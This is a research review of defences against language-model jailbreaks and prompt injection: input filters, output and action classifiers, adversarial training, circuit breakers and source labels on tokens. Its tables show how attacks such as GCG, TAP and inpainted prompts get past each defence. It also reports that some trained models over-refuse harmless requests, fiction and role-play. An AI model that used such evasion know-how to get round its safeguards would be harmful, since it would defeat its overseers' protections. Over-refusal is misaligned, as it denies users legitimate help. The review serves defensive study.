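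The filter needs only 1.7 GB of GPU memory and a single pass over the prompt. The paper doesn't report a plain false positive rate, but most benchmark scores changed by 1.5% or less with the filter switched on. Scores on two tests of everyday reasoning fell by 3% to 5%, probably because the filter deleted parts of some ordinary questions.

The filter did well against a trick that repeats part of the prompt to evade perplexity filters. But Khachaturov and Mullins didn't search for suffixes that would fool their own classifier, and the suffixes they tested came from the same kinds of generator as the training data. Other classifiers have failed under direct attack, including Kumar and colleagues' small classifier and the open safety classifier in *Claudini*. This one is probably vulnerable too if attackers can obtain a copy.

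General-purpose classifiers don't depend on the attack having a suffix. Shi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma, an open Google model for moderating content, emails containing prompt injections and asked it whether the assistant was following instructions that hadn't come from the user.

| Target model | Beam Search caught | Actor Critic caught | TAP caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
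| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71.1% | 63.6% | 89.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.7% | 97.6% | 96.4% | 31.1% |

Unlike a perplexity filter, the classifier caught readable attacks about as often as partly unreadable ones. But it flagged so many harmless emails that no email assistant could use it in this form. Shi and colleagues think this is because the harmless emails were spam, which may resemble the content that ShieldGemma learned to flag. In a test with other ordinary emails, the classifier raised no false alarms. A false positive rate measured on one kind of email may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

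The assistant can also act as its own detector. When asked whether the material it had just read contained a prompt injection, Gemini 1.5 Pro detected at least 98.7% of each kind of attack and flagged 2% of harmless emails. But the detection rate depends heavily on the wording of the question, and it ranged from 22.8% to 81.6% across three descriptions of prompt injection.

### Checking the reply or the action

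An attacker can use any input that works, but still needs a particular kind of output. A jailbreak has to produce a useful harmful answer, and an injection that steals a passport number has to produce a function call that sends it somewhere. The answer or function call looks much the same whether the prompt was a role-play or a line of word fragments, so checking the output doesn't depend on the input being readable. In Li and Liu's tests, a classifier that checked replies blocked fluent suffixes, GCG suffixes and random characters about equally well.

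Shi and colleagues' User Instruction Classifier applies this idea to agents. It is a separate model that receives only the user's request and the action the assistant proposes. Text hidden in an email or calendar event can't influence it directly, because it doesn't receive that content. If the user asked for a summary and the assistant proposes to send an email, the classifier can detect the mismatch without identifying its cause.

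Shi and colleagues tested this defence in the calendar scenario, with a passport number as the target. When attacks were designed with the defence in place, the best Beam Search injection succeeded 0.4% of the time, the best TAP injection succeeded 3% of the time, and Actor Critic never succeeded.

This was an easy case because the attacker's goal was very different from the user's. If a user asks the assistant to forward work emails to a work account and an injected instruction changes the address, the classifier may approve the action because the user did ask to forward emails. An attacker could also try to make the assistant write a function call that contains a second injection, aimed at the classifier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions that seem unrelated to the user's request.

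The method doesn't work for jailbreaks because the user is the attacker, so there is no trusted request to compare the reply with. A developer has to check instead whether the reply itself is harmful, which is harder to define than whether an action matches a request. The service also has to generate the reply before checking it, so it uses the computation even if it discards the result.

### Results under adaptive attack

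Shi and colleagues compared several of these defences on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario. They tested each defence first against injections developed on the undefended model, then by running the attacks again with the defence in place. The table shows the success rate of the best injection in each test. Without a defence, the best Beam Search injection succeeded 98.6% of the time and the best TAP injection 100%.

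| Defence | Beam Search, reused | Beam Search, adapted | TAP, reused | TAP, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 97.8% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Spotlighting | 13.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| Paraphrasing | 17.6% | 4.8% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Assistant checks for injections | 21.2% | 66.2% | 18.0% | 26.0% |
| Classifier that reads the untrusted text | 0.4% | 14.8% | 37.6% | 10.8% |
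| Warning after the untrusted text | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.8% |
| User Instruction Classifier | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting an attack sometimes made it less effective. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the attack's search a misleading signal without making the model much safer. An attacker could use whichever injection worked better, so the higher figure in each pair better reflects the risk.

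Most of the defences let at least one attack achieve a high success rate. With paraphrasing, the success rate was 17.6% for Beam Search but 95.2% for TAP. The perplexity filter did worst, even though a similar filter had caught about 70% of Beam Search injections on Gemini 1.5. This is probably because the table counts only the best injection, and an attacker with several to choose from can use one that passes the filter.

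The strongest of the defences that change the prompt was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal the user's private information. But it may also stop the assistant from sharing information the user wants shared, for example to book a flight.

Xiu and colleagues tested three defences on Llama-3. GCG's success rate was 0% against a perplexity filter, 2% against SmoothLLM and 12% against paraphrasing. The researchers' own attack succeeded 87%, 99% and 98% of the time against the same defences. It samples replies from the model, picks a harmful one that the model is already fairly likely to give, and searches for a suffix that leads to it. These suffixes averaged about three tokens and were often ordinary phrases. They had low perplexity, and their meaning survived both spelling errors and paraphrasing.

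Xiu and colleagues didn't test erase-and-check, but it should do much better against these suffixes. Their harmful requests came from AdvBench, and Kumar and colleagues' two classifiers recognised 92% and 100% of plain requests from that collection. Once erase-and-check had deleted a three-token suffix, the classifier would see the plain request and would usually flag it. The attacker would then have to use a suffix longer than the erasure limit or reword the request.

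## Can training make a model resist them?

Training can make a model resist GCG, but training against one kind of attack often doesn't protect it against another. Models trained on readable attacks are usually still vulnerable to GCG, and one model trained on GCG suffixes was still vulnerable to several readable attacks. Combining different kinds of training works better against both, but the resulting models refuse many harmless requests.

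### Training on optimised suffixes

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model while training it and adjusts the weights so that the attacks stop working. The objective has one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over x̂ in N(x) of L(θ, x̂) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a harmful request, N(x) is the set of attacks allowed on that request, and L is a loss that is high when the model complies. E is the average over requests. The inner problem is to find the most damaging attack, and the outer one is to choose weights that make even this attack fail. N(x) could contain suffixes, rewordings or both, and the choice matters a great deal.

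The developer has to keep repeating the inner search, because attacks that worked on the original model may miss the weaknesses of the partly trained one. This takes a lot of compute with GCG. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, generating a single suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on one GPU. The paper's training run had 500 updates with eight suffixes each, so generating every suffix from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

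They avoided most of this computation with a method called R2D2, which keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks. Before each update, they took eight from the pool, improved them slightly against the current model and trained on the results. They also periodically restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. The whole run took 128 GPU-hours.

The training loss had three terms. The first was −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the agreeing opening that GCG optimizes for, so this term grew as that opening became more likely. The second rewarded a refusal, and the third kept the model good at ordinary conversation.

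GCG succeeded on 5.5% of requests to the trained model, compared with 69.5% for Zephyr, a chatbot built from the same base model without safety training. This was a large improvement on earlier attempts at adversarial training for chatbots.

### Does the protection carry over?

R2D2 helped much less against readable attacks that rewrite the whole request. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model may need to train on several different attacks to become robust in general.

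In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite test. They trained four open models to refuse harmful requests that a language model had reworded, each using one of 40 persuasion strategies. They then attacked the trained models with GCG.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3 on another kind of natural-language prompt. They started with a harmful reply and used a diffusion language model to write prompts that might have led to it. Such a model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, a process called inpainting.

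| Model | Trained on | Attacked with | Success before | Success after | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | Persuasive rewrites | GCG | 85% | 55% | Dékány and colleagues |
| Llama-3 8B | Persuasive rewrites | GCG | 47.5% | 52.5% | Dékány and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Persuasive rewrites | GCG | 70% | 67.5% | Dékány and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Persuasive rewrites | GCG | 70% | 80% | Dékány and colleagues |
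| Llama-3 8B | Inpainted prompts | GCG | 39% | 20% | Hu and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | GCG | PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | GCG | TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | GCG | PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | Dékány and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | GCG | TAP | 85% | 15% | Dékány and colleagues |
| Zephyr 7B | GCG | Persuasive rewrites | 87.5% | 65% | Dékány and colleagues |

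Across the four models trained on persuasive rewrites, the average success rate of those rewrites fell from 62.5% to 12.5%, while GCG's fell only from 68% to 64%. GCG succeeded on two more requests against Llama-3 and four more against the larger Qwen model, but each test used just 40 requests, so these increases could easily be due to chance.

The drop on Zephyr is too large to be chance, but it may have little to do with the rewrites. Zephyr answered 85% of plain harmful requests before training and only 17.5% after, so it had mainly learned to refuse. Llama-3 already refused most plain requests, and its resistance to GCG didn't improve. Hu and colleagues' result also fits this explanation. Their training halved GCG's success rate, but it also cut the success rate of plain requests from 33% to 4%. Readable training may help against GCG mostly by teaching models with weak refusals to refuse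 harmful requests more reliably.

The evidence in the other direction is inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that PAIR and TAP still worked well on the R2D2 model, while Dékány and colleagues found that they usually failed on the same released model. The difference must come from how the two groups ran the attacks, chose the requests or judged the replies. Both groups found that GCG almost never succeeded against R2D2, but that at least one readable attack still succeeded more than half the time.

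Training on one readable attack doesn't fully protect against other readable attacks either. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker without examples of jailbreaks, then trained Llama-3.1 to refuse the attacker's rewrites. This training lowered a score for how harmful and useful the model's replies were by an average of 43.2% on five readable attacks it hadn't trained on. The same procedure with PAIR's attacks lowered the score by only 28.6%, even though PAIR was one of the five test attacks.

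GCG suffixes never worked on the model trained on the new attacker's rewrites, but Markasserithodi and colleagues tested only suffixes found on other models. The original Llama-3.1 might have resisted many of those too, and searching for new suffixes on the trained model itself would have been a much harder test. These experiments on small models also don't show how well GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on GPT-Red's mostly readable attacks, would resist such a search.

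### Training without any text

A developer can also train a model against disturbances to its internal numbers. Attackers can't type these disturbances into a chatbot, but a developer can change the numbers directly, without finding text that would produce the same change. Finding a harmful disturbance takes only a few gradient calculations, rather than tests of thousands of token swaps.

Continuous adversarial training disturbs the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, while latent adversarial training disturbs the activations in later layers. In both, the developer usually finds a disturbance of limited size that makes the model comply, then trains the model to refuse despite it. Dékány and colleagues estimate that training Zephyr cost $20 with the first method, $8 with the second and $192 with R2D2.

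In principle, this could protect against both readable and unintelligible prompts, because a prompt can affect the reply only through these numbers. If no disturbance up to a certain size makes the model comply, then no prompt with the same effect as one of those disturbances can make it comply.

When Dékány and colleagues applied continuous adversarial training to Llama-3, GCG's success rate fell from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR's rose from 67.5% to 70% and TAP's stayed at 47.5%. This is probably because GCG adds text to the original request without changing it, while PAIR and TAP replace most of its words. The rewritten request can then be too different from the original for the training to cover.

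Hu and colleagues got better results against PAIR with the same method and model. PAIR's success rate fell from 30% to 13%, and GCG's fell from 39% to 4%. But inpainted prompts still worked for 88% of requests.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, cut the computation per training step of latent adversarial training by an average of 29.6% with two changes. They froze the original model and trained only a small correction to its activations, using at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model has. They also searched for disturbances on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the units in certain layers.

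They tested this on classifiers, using GCG suffixes meant to change the model's classification of a film review. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1, with computation measured in trillions of operations per training step.

| Training | GCG success | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97% | None |
| R2D2 | 58% | 3,750 |
| Full latent training | 2% | 167 |
| Cheaper latent training | 15% | 140 |

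Full latent training resisted GCG much better than R2D2 did, even though R2D2 trained on GCG suffixes and used more than 20 times as much computation per step. He et al. note that R2D2 might improve with more training. The results come from classifiers, which only choose a label, so they may not apply to chatbots, which write replies.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also work on activations but don't require the developer to search for an attack. Training redirects the activations that lead to harmful text, so that the model can't keep producing it. A second part of the training keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were. The idea is that many different attacks have to produce similar harmful activations, so a developer can block those activations without knowing which attacks to expect.

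In Hu and colleagues' tests of a Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on only 3% of requests and PAIR on 9%. But an attack called Best-of-N, which tries many randomly altered versions of a request, succeeded on 56%, and inpainted prompts succeeded on 92%. Kumar, Liao and colleagues also found that gibberish suffixes from AmpleGCG-Plus could get past circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are therefore vulnerable to both readable and unintelligible prompts, even though standard GCG rarely works against them.

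### Combining several kinds of training

Dékány and colleagues combined readable, persuasive rewrites of harmful requests with disturbances to the numbers that represent the text inside the model. Half of their training batches started from plain requests and half from rewrites, and they added a disturbance in both cases. The training therefore covered inputs near the rewrites that disturbing the plain requests wouldn't reach.

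Training Llama-3 against attacks cut PAIR's success rate to 2.5% and GCG's to 22.5%. When GCG suffixes made up 10% of the training attacks, GCG's success rate also fell to 2.5%, but the estimated cost rose from about $8 to $64. Preparing all the attacks in advance using the original model, instead of generating them during training, raised the share of requests for which at least one test attack worked from 25% to 52.5%.

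Hu and colleagues then tested the version that included GCG suffixes. GCG succeeded on 4% of requests and PAIR on 3%, but inpainted prompts succeeded on 77%. Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training can fail because it uses too narrow a range of prompts or because it doesn't find the worst disturbance of each prompt. More GCG suffixes would help with the second problem but not much with the first.

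Their own method adds disturbances to inpainted prompts. On Llama-3, it reduced the success rate to 8% for both GCG and PAIR, and to 32% for inpainted prompts. At least one of their attacks succeeded for 36% of requests, compared with 77% under the next best method.

The quality of the readable prompts also mattered. For each harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts, then trained one model on the 16 most effective and another on the 16 least effective. The model trained on the most effective prompts resisted inpainted prompts for 78% of requests, compared with only 39% for the other, at similar rates of compliance with harmless requests. A developer who adds random gibberish to the training data may therefore gain little, because most of it wouldn't have worked as an attack.

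### Gemini 2.5

Google used both readable and partly unreadable attacks to train Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. Shi and colleagues generated injections with TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search. They gave the successful ones to a language model, which adapted them to new situations and produced thousands more.

To get examples of good replies, Google's researchers then repeated the successful attacks with a warning in the prompt, and kept the replies in which the model ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They trained Gemini on these examples without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which they kept for testing.

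The table compares new attacks on Gemini 2.5 with the earlier attacks on Gemini 2.0. In each case, the attacker wanted a passport number.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

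The average success rate fell by about 85 percentage points for Beam Search, but by only 29 points for the two readable attacks. Resistance to Beam Search carried over to the calendar tool, while resistance to TAP barely did. These results are encouraging for defending against unintelligible prompts, but they aren't evidence that training on readable attacks alone protects against them. It is also unclear how much unreadable text Gemini trained on, because the language model that adapted the injections may have removed many of the random tokens.

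Gemini 2.5 was also a new and more capable model, so the training may not account for all the change. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability partly explains why it resisted readable attacks less well, since a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's. They recommend combining the training with other defences. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%.

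### Marking where each token came from

Prompt injection works partly because a model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) changed the model's architecture so that every token carries a label for its source. The application labels each token as the developer's instructions, the model's own output, trusted text such as the user's messages, or untrusted text.

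The labels affect attention. Before the model turns the score for each pair of tokens into a weight, it adds a number that depends only on their labels:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first term is the usual score, which depends on the tokens' content, and the second depends on their labels, rᵢ and rⱼ. B starts out strongly negative when the model's output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text, and training then adjusts it. If B were −10, an untrusted token's weight relative to the other tokens would fall by a factor of about 22,000. An attacker can optimise the words in an email, but can't change the label that the application gives them.

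Zhang and colleagues trained the modified model first on ordinary tasks, then on examples containing injections it should ignore. They optimised attacks directly against Llama-3, with full access to its weights.

| Model | GCG success |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.71% |
| Same injection training, without the new architecture | 3.19% |
| Injection training and the new architecture | 1.44% |

Most of the improvement against GCG came from the training examples. The architecture made a larger difference against NeuExe, another optimised attack, which succeeded 19.69% of the time with training alone and 1.56% with both training and the new architecture. When the researchers switched off the attention adjustment in the finished Llama-3 model, ordinary injections succeeded between 68% and 90% of the time, depending on the test. This shows that the finished model relies on the adjustment, although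 a model trained without it can learn to resist many injections in another way.

The training labels were more precise than a real application could provide. Zhang and colleagues inserted each injection into a document and marked the injection as untrusted and the rest as trusted. A real application can identify an email as coming from a stranger, but not which sentence is the attack. It would have to mark the whole email as untrusted, and the model might then ignore information the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suppresses legitimate text along with attacks, and suggest using more labels or adding a detector.

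The method also doesn't protect against ordinary jailbreaks, because a user's own message counts as trusted. In the researchers' tests, jailbreaks never worked on three of the modified models, but only because the application had marked the jailbreak text as untrusted.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can resist every attack by refusing every request, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of how often the model answers harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal excessive caution. The table shows how many each model answered.

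| Model | No adversarial training | Persuasive rewrites | Disturbances only | Rewrites and disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% | 94.0% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 98.0% | 84.4% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% | 71.6% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% | 92.0% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

Training on readable rewrites did the least damage but gave little protection against GCG. The R2D2 model answered only 33.6% of these requests. It also answered only 30% of a set of 40 simple, harmless questions phrased like harmful ones, while Zephyr had answered all 40. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that R2D2 preserved general performance, based on its score of 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning, compared with 6.5 for a similar model. That score evidently didn't reflect how often the model refused.

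Training on readable attacks can also make a model too cautious. Markasserithodi and colleagues' model answered only 44.4% of XSTest's requests, and 8% of those about harmless situations in games or fiction. It had learned to treat role-play and stories as signs of a jailbreak, because jailbreaks often use them. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because it got worse at tasks that need reasoning. It refused none of 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, but it had been trained on other instructions from that dataset.

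Circuit breakers seem to do less harm. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the model with circuit breakers answered 67.2% of XSTest's requests, about the same as the original Llama-3 at 66.0%. But its training had included XSTest, so this doesn't show how it would treat new requests. (The original model's score is much lower than in Dékány and colleagues' tests, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

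Google reports that training Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks caused no noticeable loss of ability, and the model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard when it launched. Learning to ignore instructions in an email may be easier without side effects than learning to refuse harmful requests, because the user's request shows what the model should be doing. But a leaderboard score wouldn't show whether the model had started to ignore legitimate instructions in documents.

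### Resisting a search and resisting any input

A low success rate for GCG can mean that few working strings exist, or only that GCG fails to find them. When He and colleagues tested a Qwen classifier trained with the lower-compute method, GCG succeeded 26% of the time, while repeatedly trying random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time. GCG therefore missed working suffixes for at least some texts. Full latent training reduced the success rate of random suffixes to 6%, so this weakness came from the lower-compute method and not from latent training in general.

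None of these training methods guarantees that a model will resist every suffix, even a short one. Erase-and-check does offer such a guarantee for harmful requests that its classifier recognises. A developer who relies on training can only keep testing the model, preferably with attacks not used in training.

A model's resistance also depends on how much computation the attacker has. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation an attacker needs to reach a given chance of success, rather than the success rate for a fixed amount. It compares versions of Tulu 3, a family of open models, from different stages of training. Neither GCG nor PAIR reached a 50% chance of success within the computation allowed against the version trained only on example answers. Versions that were then trained on preferences between answers, and later on automatically checked tasks, were easier to attack.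 Later training can therefore undo some of a model's resistance, so a developer should repeat the token search on the version it plans to release.
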